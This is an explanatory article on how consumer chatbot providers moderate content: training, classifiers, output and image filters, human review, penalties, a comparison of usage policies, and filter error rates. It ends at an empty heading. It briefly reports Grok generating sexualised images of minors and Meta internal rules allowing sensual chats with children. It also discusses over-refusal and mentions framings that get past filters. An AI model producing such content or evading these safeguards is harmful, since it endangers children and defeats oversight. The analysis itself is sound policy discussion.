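# Content moderation in consumer chatbots: harm filters, appeals and tiered access

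## Where a provider can intervene in a conversation

Content moderation means deciding what an online service will carry and what happens to people who break its rules. The term comes from social media, where it mostly means taking down posts. In a consumer chatbot, it covers what the product will write or draw, the software that checks requests and answers, and the penalties for breaking the rules. The provider, the company that runs the chatbot and sets its rules, makes most of these decisions. The main providers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok), Meta (Meta AI) and Microsoft (Copilot). Midjourney runs an image generator, and Character.AI runs a service for role-play with invented characters.

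*AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) separates three places where moderation can happen: inside the model, in a filter around it, and in restrictions on use. This division is still useful. The restrictions now usually take the form of a usage policy, a published list of what users may not do with the provider's products.

### The app and the API

Providers generally offer their models through a consumer product, which is their own app or website for individuals, and through an API (application programming interface), which developers use to send requests from their own software. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, defines a developer as a customer of the API. A user is anyone who talks to an OpenAI product or to a third-party application built on the API, such as a shop's customer service bot.

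A provider knows much less about who is behind an API request than about who is using its own app, where each person has an account with a history. The request may come from a developer, a developer's customer or an automated process, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model cannot determine whether there is a separate end user. Some of the checking therefore passes to the developer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on models already in use, records that Google's Vertex AI lets developers configure filters for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit material. OpenAI gives developers a free service that scores text and images for harm, and its safety guidance to them is advisory. ChatGPT users get the settings that OpenAI has chosen. In return, OpenAI accepts some duties in its own apps that it only encourages API developers to take on, such as openness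 about the important rules behind the model's behaviour.

In mid-2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans for individuals, and Business and Enterprise plans for organisations. Anthropic sells Free, Pro, Max and Ultra to individuals, and Team and Enterprise to organisations. The plans for organisations add tools for the customer's administrators, including audit logs at the Enterprise level, so an employer may have some oversight of its own. A subscription normally doesn't include API access, and OpenAI bills API use separately, according to its *What is ChatGPT Plus?*. However, Plus subscribers can let participating outside tools draw on their allowance, and Anthropic's two highest individual plans come with a monthly API credit.

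### One request, step by step

Suppose a novelist with an ordinary paid account asks a chatbot for a siege scene in which a soldier kills a prisoner, described in close, bloody detail, and then for an illustration of it. OpenAI's rules, at least, allow this. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the February 2025 version, which treats gore as sensitive content that the model may produce in appropriate contexts. The request is borderline because each system that handles it has to recognise that the context is appropriate.

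A provider first intervenes when it trains the model, before the user types anything. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a model that learns from a written constitution of principles, while human trainers review its answers and reinforce the better and safer ones. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that ChatGPT is trained to tell fictional or historical talk of violence from real planning, and to refuse to give instructions or tactics that could meaningfully enable an attack. A novelist who asks for a siege scene will therefore probably get it, but if the besiegers use a home-made bomb, the model may describe the explosion and leave out the recipe. This counts as a refusal, which is an answer in which the model declines all or part of a request, though a partial refusal is easy to miss.

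Context can change the model's default behavior. In OpenAI's scheme, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. But users cannot override the root rules, which mostly prohibit help with catastrophic harm, direct physical harm and lawbreaking.

Her message also goes through a classifier, an automated system that scores text or images for a kind of harm and triggers an action above a set score. It is separate from the model that writes the scene, though the two may be closely related. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that its classifiers are versions of Claude and that several can run at once, each for a different type of harm. When one is triggered, Anthropic can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the background text that guides the model's replies. In a narrow set of cases, it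 stops the answer. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. University of Pennsylvania researchers had a similar experience when they gave ChatGPT a synopsis of the first episode of *Game of Thrones* and asked for a script. They got a red box with a warning about usage policies and no script, Penn Engineering reported in 2024.

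A further check covers the answer. A former member of Meta's generative AI safety team writes in *Speed-Running Content Moderation* that most teams show the text while this check is still running, assuming most answers are fine. A block can then arrive after the novelist has read the first paragraphs. The same writer thinks providers rely on the wrong stages. Training should handle most of the moderation, the check on the prompt should mainly give the model information about the situation, and an output filter that catches a great deal is a sign that the earlier stages are failing. This would serve a novelist better, since judging context is what a well-trained model does best. A separate filter is still useful when a clever framing gets past the model's training.

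The illustration goes through more steps than the written scene. In the process described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a September 2026 release, a language model first checks the request against policy and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks all the input text and images. If the novelist uploads a photograph of an actor to give the prisoner a face, the system assesses the photograph and her instructions together, in case the edit is malicious. The same safety model then checks the finished picture, and OpenAI shows the picture only if it passes. The system can therefore block the novelist's picture even if she used the same description to get her written scene.

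Each flag can also affect how her account is treated later. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and remove them after a period with few or no violations. The same prompt can then pass on one account and fail on another. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions of chatbots and image generators by Gao, Chen and colleagues, found similar complaints. The University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads* summarises them as identical requests having different outcomes, seemingly by luck or by account. Stricter filters for some accounts could explain this, but so could randomness in the models. OpenAI also looks for patterns within and across long conversations, because some risks only become clear over time. That is sensible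 for detecting threats but awkward for someone who spends a whole winter writing about a siege.

Human reviewers may then look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time. At OpenAI, they decide whether it breaks the rules, needs a closer look or can be dropped. OpenAI says it uses human review because automated systems can detect a signal but miss intent or nuance. For example, a reviewer may be the first to recognise that a killing is a scene in a novel. This also means that a stranger reads an unpublished draft, though under confidentiality rules. It is less clear how often human review happens. OpenAI's April 2026 post on community safety describes trained staff routinely assessing flagged accounts and conversations, but its *Transparency & content moderation*, updated a week later, says only that its team "may" review flagged content. The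 weaker wording is probably closer to what happens with routine warnings and blocks.

The last intervention is an enforcement action, which penalizes a user or account. OpenAI may issue a warning, limit sharing or access, or terminate the account, depending on legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. It describes bans as rare but says it has zero tolerance for using its services to help with real violence, and a ban for this may extend to the person's other accounts. If reviewers find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Users who think a penalty is a mistake can appeal by asking the company to review it.

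To a novelist, a refusal, a filter and a penalty can feel the same, but they call for different responses. A refusal comes from the model, and she can often get past it by honestly explaining the book. A filter is separate software that can block a scene the model would have written, and rewording or luck may help. A penalty applies to her and outlasts the conversation, but it need not follow from a refusal or a filter. Most refusals presumably have no further consequences for the user, while a later review can lead to a penalty for a conversation in which the model answered everything.

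### How this differs from moderating social media

Chatbot providers adopted much of the vocabulary of social media moderation. The two settings differ more than the written policies, which Gao and colleagues found much alike in structure: they cover what the company forbids, how it detects violations and what happens after a violation.

Most exchanges with a chatbot are private. On a social network, other people see, report and share a post, and their behaviour helps the platform judge it. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* describes how a misinformation classifier on a social network might barely look at a post's content and rely instead on the speed and pattern of resharing. A conversation between one person and one chatbot produces no such pattern. Providers can still compare accounts, but they have little except the words to judge a single fictional scene by, and a murder scene shares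 many of its words with a threat.

A message board checks what its members post, but a chatbot provider has to judge both the user's prompt and its own model's reply. The policies that Gao and colleagues read cover both, though only the user can be penalized. If a novelist's loosely worded prompt produces something far gorier than she wanted, the model is arguably at fault, but the flag may still go on her record.

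An appeal can restore a post that a social network removed by mistake, but when a chatbot refuses to write a novelist's scene, there is nothing to restore. She can try again, and the provider can lift any penalty she received. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, points out that chatbot moderation tends to happen before the user sees any content and is often invisible, since the model usually replies with something. If a prisoner in her story dies offstage, the novelist cannot tell whether the cause was a rule or the model's usual style. Appel nevertheless regards the differences as mostly ones of degree, so that lessons from regulating social media carry over. That seems right for transparency and outside audits but less convincing for remedies, because so much of social media regulation depends on having a post to dispute.

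Parts of these products work like social media. Users can share links to conversations, publish custom versions of ChatGPT (GPTs) in a store, and post in forums. OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 lists the matching measures: disabling a link, removing a GPT from the store, and removing a forum post. The distinction matters legally. Anthropic holds that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online services on moderation, explanations and complaints. If the novelist posts her illustration on a social network, that network's moderation applies too. The platforms covered in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) commonly apply their existing content rules to AI-made posts.

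### Two kinds of error

Every stage can produce false positives, where the system wrongly flags permitted content or a rule-abiding user, and false negatives, where the filter misses a violation. Anthropic tells users to expect both. With a given classifier, reducing one type of error increases the other. Lowering the threshold flags more people planning harm but also more novelists, and raising it lets more of both through.

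False positives and false negatives harm different people. A false positive harms a user who did nothing wrong, and the harm grows at later points of intervention, from a minute of rewording after a needless refusal to the loss of an account after a mistaken ban. Some of this harm is hard to see. One Reddit user in the Chicago study described becoming so wary of arbitrary warnings that they stopped using the tool. The harm is also uneven, since moderation filters have a history of wrongly flagging content by and about marginalised groups, as *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2025) recounts. A false negative mostly hurts someone other than the user, such as the target of a threat or the person whose face ends up in a fake image. Sometimes it hurts the user, as when a filter misses signs of self-harm.

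Missed violations and wrongful blocks can both hurt a provider. A missed violation can lead to a lawsuit or bad press, and OpenAI's Model Spec lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims. Wrongly blocking a novelist's request seldom makes the news. This difference is likely to push providers towards strictness, with competition as the main force on the other side. OpenAI explicitly relies on competition in the case of developers, expecting those who restrict their users too much to lose out in an open market.

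A provider that knows something about its users can sort them into tiers, or levels of access, based on payment, age or verified profession. Paying users get more use and more capable models. Age can change the rules that apply to a user, and OpenAI's Model Spec expressly allows instructions that vary by age. A verified profession can give users access to work that the provider would otherwise restrict, and Anthropic's *Safeguards* help articles include one on a Cyber Verification Program.

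## What the published rules forbid

All the main providers publish rules for their users, though the names and lengths vary widely. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026, replacing a version dated October 29, 2025. Little of the revision concerns an ordinary adult using ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), it deals with training rival models, national security work, high-stakes uses, services that pass on access to OpenAI's models, and protections for children and teenagers. The lines on self-harm and weapons are the same as in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025).

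Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is far more detailed. It is dated November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in an online archive of companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* is dated December 17, 2024. Google presented that version as a simpler wording of existing rules in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. A separate, undated page, Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, covers what Gemini should not produce.

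xAI, the company behind Grok, is now called SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence. Its acceptable use policy (SpaceXSI, 2026) took effect on August 14, 2026. Copilot's rules are a short code of conduct inside its terms of use (Microsoft, 2025), which took effect on October 24, 2025. Microsoft (2026) also revised its wider Services Agreement, effective September 30, 2026, but its summary of the revision listed no change to the general code of conduct. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* are undated but seem stable, since ConductAtlas' archive entry *Midjourney Community Guidelines* showed no recorded change as of October 2026.

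Meta's rules are harder to determine. Its general Terms of Service, dated January 1, 2025, refer users of its AI features to separate Meta AI Terms, according to ConductAtlas. Somantix Ledger, a newsletter that tracks such documents, reported in 2026 that Meta had deleted six prohibitions from its AI terms, all matching practices that the EU's AI Act bans. The report did not establish whether Meta had kept them in its regional terms. The deletions are weak evidence of a change in policy, since a company can drop a clause that another document already covers.

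### Rules for users and rules for models

OpenAI writes its usage policies for people and its Model Spec for the model. Anthropic divides its Usage Policy and its constitution the same way. The January 2026 version of the constitution mostly explains to Claude why it should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Google's rules for users begin "Do not engage in", while its guidelines for the app begin "Gemini should not generate". Google trains Gemini to follow the guidelines, and it can restrict the accounts of users who break the rules.

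The rules for users and the rules for the chatbot can forbid different things. The novelist from the previous section wants a bloody siege scene. Google forbids users to generate content that facilitates or incites violence, and a medieval killing in a novel does neither. The Gemini guidelines go further and rule out "gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional", with excessive blood and gore as an example, although Google adds that context matters and that it considers artistic uses. Gemini may therefore tone the scene down or decline to write it, even though the novelist broke no rule by asking. OpenAI's usage policies don't mention gore in fiction for adults, so whether ChatGPT should write the scene depends on the Model Spec.

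Anthropic confirms that a block is not in itself a sign of a violation. Assuming that a response proves the request was allowed is riskier for the user. Midjourney warns that an input may be forbidden even if the automatic filter lets it through, and Google admits that Gemini sometimes produces content that its guidelines rule out. If a harmless Midjourney prompt produces an explicit picture, the company expects the user to delete it.

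On paper, a user can break the rules with a prompt that the chatbot refuses. Anthropic's ban on explicit content covers anyone who uses Claude to "depict or request" sex acts, and Midjourney forbids attempts to create adult content. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also gives attempts as examples of misuse. Banning attempts makes sense because someone who tries forty ways of getting a bomb recipe is a concern even if all forty fail. It works less well for a person who asks once, out of curiosity or because the rule was unclear.

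A rule for users doesn't prevent the model from producing the content it forbids. *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (Bloomberg Law, January 2026) reported that Grok had created and published sexualised images of minors on X, in apparent violation of its maker's acceptable use policy. The policy gave the company grounds to act against users who requested the images, but Grok had already made them.

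Meta's published policy conflicted with an internal document. Reuters reported in 2025 that the company's internal standards for its chatbots had accepted some sensual talk with children. Dawn carried the story as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, in which Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and said that Meta had removed them. Readers of the public rules could not have discovered what the internal standards accepted, which is a strong argument for publishing the rules for models as well, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do at least in part.

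### Five subjects compared

The providers disagree most about sex in fiction and about politics. In the table, words in brackets mark rules that depend on purpose, consent or context. "Silent" means that no rule mentions the subject, although a general ban on causing harm or breaking the law may still apply.

| Provider | Sexual content about fictional adults | Self-harm | Images of real people | Political persuasion | Weapons |
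|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Silent, apart from a ban on "sexual violence" | No "promotion or facilitation" | No likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity" (consent, context) | No "political campaigning" or lobbying | No "development, procurement, or use", conventional weapons included |
| Anthropic | No sex acts, fetish content or "erotic chats" | Users may not "promote, facilitate, or glamorize" it | No intimate images without consent (consent); no misleading impersonation (purpose) | No deception or voter suppression (purpose); otherwise silent | No designing, making, modifying or testing; no illegal acquisition |
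| Google | Users: nothing made for "pornography or sexual gratification" (purpose). Gemini: no "erotic content" (context) | Users may not facilitate it; Gemini should give no instructions | No intimate images without consent (consent); no impersonation "in order to deceive" (purpose) | No misleading claims about democratic processes "in order to deceive" (purpose) | Users: silent. Gemini: no "guides for building weapons" |
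| SpaceXSI | Silent | Not named; no "critically harming" human life, the user's own included | No "undressing or nudifying real persons"; no deceptive impersonation (purpose) | Silent | Only biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons |
| Microsoft | No "adult content" | No using Copilot to harm oneself; no glorifying suicide | No creating or editing "without their permission" (consent) | No disinformation or deceptive election content (purpose) | Silent |
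| Midjourney | No "adult content", nudity included | Silent, though the gore rule covers many such images | Nothing that "could be used to harass, abuse, defame" (context) | No images for campaigns or to influence an election (purpose) | Silent, though images of shootings count as gore |

Suppose the novelist adds a love scene. Anthropic's ban has no exception for fiction, but it is listed under sexually explicit content, so a line saying that two characters spent the night together is presumably allowed. Google's user policy allows or forbids the scene depending on her purpose. She could say in good faith that it serves the plot, but Gemini may still decline because of the guideline against erotic content.

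Microsoft doesn't define "adult content" in its Copilot terms. Its *Policies*, which explain the general rules for its consumer services, allow limited exceptions for art, education, research and news. It is unclear how much these exceptions help Copilot users, because the Copilot terms prevail where they conflict with the Services Agreement.

Neither OpenAI's nor SpaceXSI's usage rules address consensual sex between fictional adults. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated October 27, warn that suggestive prompts or certain features may lead to "sexual situations, or violence", so the company evidently doesn't regard all such output as a breach. OpenAI's usage policies contain no similar warning, and users learn what ChatGPT will write from the Model Spec or by trying. SpaceXSI's terms do not govern Grok inside the social network X, where X's own terms apply, so Grok users can be under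 different contracts.

The providers' rules on self-harm are more alike. Most forbid promoting or facilitating it, which still allows a novel about a suicide or someone's description of their own despair. Microsoft explicitly says that people should be able to talk about mental health and share their stories. Anthropic lists asking for methods among its violations, so a suicidal person who asks for one breaks a rule meant to protect them. Such a request is a good reason to withhold the method but a poor reason to penalize the account.

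Rules about images of real people mostly depend on consent or deception, and small differences in wording can change what they forbid. OpenAI's rule applies only to images that are made without consent and could pass as authentic, so it should allow an obvious cartoon of a mayor drawn without permission. Microsoft requires permission to create or edit any image of another person. Read literally, that forbids the cartoon, and also a birthday card made from a friend's photograph without asking. Midjourney bans "offensive or inflammatory images" of public figures, which could rule out the cartoon too, since good caricature is often both offensive and inflammatory.

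Google's position on the cartoon is less clear. Its main policy forbids impersonation meant to deceive, but Google also gives "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of a privacy violation. The rules on intimate images are simpler. SpaceXSI's ban on putting a real person's likeness into a sexual context does not mention consent, so an image would break the rule even if the person shown had agreed to it. Midjourney and Copilot ban adult content with no exception for consent. OpenAI's rule covers only "non-consensual intimate content", and a provider can hardly verify consent from an uploaded photograph. Such a rule probably works best after the person in the picture complains.

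Rules on politics differ mainly in whether they ban campaign work or only deception. OpenAI bans political campaigning, and the ban would cover even a volunteer's truthful leaflet for a council candidate. The term is broad enough that OpenAI has a separate help article on what it covers, listed in its *Privacy and policies*. Midjourney would not allow a poster for the same candidate. Anthropic permits the leaflet as long as the volunteer doesn't invent endorsements, hide who is behind it or mislead voters. Google's and Microsoft's rules also target deception. SpaceXSI has no rule on politics, though its general bans on forged endorsements and deceptive impersonation would cover the worst cases.

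Anthropic's rule on political content used to be stricter. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) announced revisions that took effect on September 15, 2025. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that they replaced blanket prohibitions with narrower limits on deceptive or disruptive uses. A broad ban is easier to apply, since a filter can recognise a campaign leaflet more easily than a lie in one. But it also takes a useful tool from people engaged in political activity that democracies encourage. Anthropic's present rule seems better for an adult writing under their own name, even if it lets some misleading material through.

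The weapons rules range from a few words to half a page. OpenAI forbids developing, buying or using weapons, including conventional ones. Read literally, this would stop a hunter from asking how to adjust a rifle sight, which OpenAI almost certainly doesn't intend. Anthropic bans designing or modifying any weapon, but bans buying one only where the purchase is illegal or evades controls. It also lists the parts of a weapons programme that worry it most, such as enriching nuclear material or making a biological agent easier to transmit. SpaceXSI names only biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons, and for Copilot only Microsoft's general bans on harm and crime apply. None of the weapons rules has its own exception for fiction, which makes sense because a working recipe is just as dangerous in a story.

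### The dispute over vague wording

The free-expression complaint is that users cannot tell in advance which lawful speech will count as a violation. Several published rules support it. Microsoft ends its list of inappropriate content with anything "otherwise disturbing or offensive", and its ban on creating "violence or gore", read literally, would cover most crime fiction. Google forbids content that facilitates "the insulting of others", which would include a good deal of satire. Midjourney also prohibits images that people could view as disturbing or in some way derogatory to a community, without saying whose view counts.

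Some rules are clear but very broad. Political campaigns are easy to recognise, and Midjourney's list of adult content is specific enough to include people in showers. The objection to these rules is that they forbid too much. An overbroad rule needs an exception or a narrower aim, rather than the definition or examples that would fix a vague one. Anthropic has rules of both types. Its ban on "misleading information" about a person, an event or a law could cover an honest but one-sided essay. Anthropic expressly exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, but only from its rule against impersonation.

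Providers' discretion adds to the uncertainty. Google says that it "may" make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm, so a novelist cannot insist on one. Microsoft reserves the right to revoke access to Copilot at its sole discretion and without notice, unless the law prevents it. SpaceXSI reserves the right to do so for "no reason where permitted by applicable law". Careful users may therefore avoid topics that the provider would have allowed.

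A 2025 study by Gao and colleagues compared the policies of 14 generative AI tools and found them comprehensive in outline but short on detail about how moderation works in practice and how a user could challenge a decision. The sample is small and the policies have since changed, but the finding still fits the current texts, which name many forbidden subjects and give few worked examples of what is allowed.

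Providers defend loose wording mainly on the grounds that they can't predict what people will do. OpenAI says people use its systems in new ways every day, and that it revises its rules both to protect users and to avoid being too restrictive. It also reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect someone. Google describes both the ways to use Gemini and the ways it can respond as limitless. Midjourney, the bluntest of the three, calls its list of rules incomplete, says it may act against users who violate the spirit of the rules, and explains that a small team is trying to suit the broadest number of people.

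This is a fair defence of a reserve power over new kinds of abuse. A list that claimed to be complete would be out of date within months, and an exact threshold would help evaders stay just within it. The argument is a much weaker defence of words like "offensive", because insults and love scenes are not new. Anthropic's change on political content is the best evidence that a provider can be more precise when it wants to. According to Neowin, the company made the change in response to feedback that the old rules were too broad and limited legitimate research and writing.

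The narrower rules are harder to apply, however, because they tend to depend on the user's purpose. Google's, for example, repeat the phrase "in order to deceive". Such rules are fairer in principle, since they don't prohibit honest uses, but the purpose is seldom clear from a prompt. A request for a fake letter from a bank reads much the same whether it comes from a fraudster or from someone preparing a training course on fraud, so the system checking it can't reliably distinguish the two.

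## How text conversations are filtered

Because a user's purpose is hard to infer from a prompt, providers combine the model's training with several automated checks. OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists among its automated methods. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, so it helps check uploads but is of little use for text.

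A blocklist is the simplest of these tools. Software compares text or a web address with a list of forbidden entries, and a match triggers an action. This is fast and predictable, but a list of words can't distinguish a threat from a line of dialogue. Blocklists work better for web addresses. Anthropic and its outside search provider block illegal and rule-breaking pages by address, so the user presumably gets search results without them.

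### Training the model to answer in part

OpenAI trained its older models to comply in full if a request looked harmless and refuse if it didn't. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* shows the weakness of this approach with a question about the battery and wiring needed to set off fireworks from a distance. The person asking may be preparing a licensed display or building a bomb. OpenAI's o3 model treated the question as harmless and gave exact figures. Given a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information, o3 replied only that it couldn't help.

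When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI switched to a method it calls safe completions, which grades the answer instead of guessing the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests in full. If the subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general information and leaves out the working details. If it can't safely help even in part, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

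In the next stage of training, the model answers new prompts, and two scoring models grade each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is the product of the two scores, *r* = *h* × *s*. In an invented example, complete instructions for a bomb might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. "I can't help with that" might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, so the reward is 0.1. A refusal that explains the problem and suggests something useful might get a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it can without giving dangerous details.

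Under OpenAI's revised policy on crime, the test is whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A chatbot can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but it should refuse a user who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information is otherwise allowed.

A safe completion looks like any other answer on the screen. Asked the fireworks question, GPT-5 declined to give the figures, named the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier. This is more useful than a flat refusal, but a licensed technician still doesn't get the figures, and a test that counts only flat refusals would not detect that.

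Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 anonymised ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects, with four answers to each. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so a second comparison, between models that differed only in their safety training, is more informative about the method. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the other model's more helpful in 30%. The method's clearest benefit is therefore to helpfulness. On malicious requests for help with crime, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe, though its failures tended to be less serious.

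### Scoring a message

OpenAI's *Moderation* describes the best-documented classifier, which developers can use for free through the Moderation API. The classifier returns 13 scores between 0 and 1, covering harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with subcategories such as threats, instructions for self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Each score is the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in that category, so 0.9 for violence means the content is almost certainly violent, not that it is extremely violent. The service also gives a yes or no for each category and an overall "flagged" verdict. In OpenAI's worked example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and only violence is marked yes.

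The categories describe what the content is about, which is of little help in deciding whether to block it. A novelist's close description of a prisoner's death fits OpenAI's definition of graphic violence exactly, so a flag would be correct even though OpenAI's rules allow the scene. A refusal can also trigger a flag, because it mentions the harmful thing the chatbot refuses to provide. OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat the scores as signals and not as automatic decisions to block.

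The threshold is the score at which a "no" becomes a "yes". The Moderation API doesn't return OpenAI's own thresholds, and in *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one participant asks for them so that developers can stop guessing. Developers can also set their own. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* stops the conversation if violence scores above 0.5. A site for war historians would probably need a higher threshold. Developers may have to revise their thresholds over time, because OpenAI keeps upgrading the classifier and the same text can score differently after an upgrade.

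The API scores the prompt and the reply separately. If a developer's product shows the reply as the model writes it, the reply's score arrives only when the text is complete. A developer who wants to check everything before the user sees it therefore has to make the user wait.

The classifier's accuracy varies by subject. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a measure that combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of violations that the classifier catches. The measure is averaged over all possible thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier scores 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment, so it is weakest on some of the subjects where a miss could do the most damage. The tests date from September 2024, although the document is from June 2026.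 OpenAI also warns of bias, because the same sentence can score differently depending on which group it names. Adding 69,000 artificial training examples raised an earlier version's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

These figures are only a rough guide to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024, the company applies a specially trained version of the API to shared conversations and custom GPTs, among other places.

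Some of Anthropic's specialised classifiers are ordinary Claude models with written instructions, and others have had extra training for the task. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds one. Staff write a "constitution" for the classifier, a set of rules about which content it should and shouldn't catch. They then create training examples from the rules, train the classifier and test it on harmful and harmless material.

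The checks on Anthropic's Claude Fable models cover everything the model takes in, including its memory of the user, search results, files and material from connected services. A novelist who uploads research notes on poisons could therefore have an innocent question about the plot blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that content users did not type can be the cause.

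### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a filter checks 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1 in 1,000 breaks the rules. If it catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, it correctly flags 950 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless conversations. Only about 9% of its 10,940 flags are correct.

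The table adds a more lenient threshold and a stricter one. Its error rates are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Setting | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Original: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly flags 3% | 990 | 10 | 29,970 | 3% |

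The strict setting catches 40 more violations than the original setting but wrongly flags 19,980 more conversations, about 500 for each extra violation caught. That may be worthwhile if the violation is an attempt to make a biological weapon and a wrong flag delays the user by a few seconds, but it would be indefensible if every flag led to a ban.

Real violations can be rarer than in the example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages (1 in 2,000) contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. With the original filter, fewer than 5% of the flags for such messages would be correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. False positives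 are easier to accept here because a flag usually leads to a more careful answer or a helpline number.

Anthropic sets some classifiers to block even requests that it considers probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to pass, so a harmful one would have to be heavily disguised. Wrongful blocks are therefore partly a result of where Anthropic chose to set the threshold, and users who complain about them are objecting to that choice.

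### Using a reasoning model as a reviewer

Providers can reduce false alarms by checking flagged content a second time. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI starts with small, fast classifiers designed to miss very little. A larger model, Safety Reasoner, then reviews what they flag, compares the chatbot's answer with a detailed list of content types, and determines how the system should respond.

To continue the example, suppose the reviewer keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. That leaves 855 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones, so 63% of the remaining flags are correct, up from 9%, but the system misses 95 more violations. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because conversations that a small classifier gets wrong are often hard for a large one too.

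A reasoning reviewer can work directly from a written policy, so a provider can change a rule without collecting thousands of new examples. But it is slow and uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, models that offer the same approach to outside developers, OpenAI adds that a classifier trained for one purpose may still do better on complex risks. The company sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait. Users then see the answer as normal, and the company steps in afterwards if the review finds something unsafe.

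OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries" for risks that emerge across several conversations. A specially trained model writes these short notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation to answer an ordinary-looking question more cautiously if the user recently talked about suicide. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about self-harm or harm to others.

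In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the notes and related training improved the rate of safe responses across several conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates in its announcement, so it is hard to know how many failures remain. The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is good, but some notes must contain mistakes, and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to a user for reasons the user can't guess.

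### Sending a request to another model

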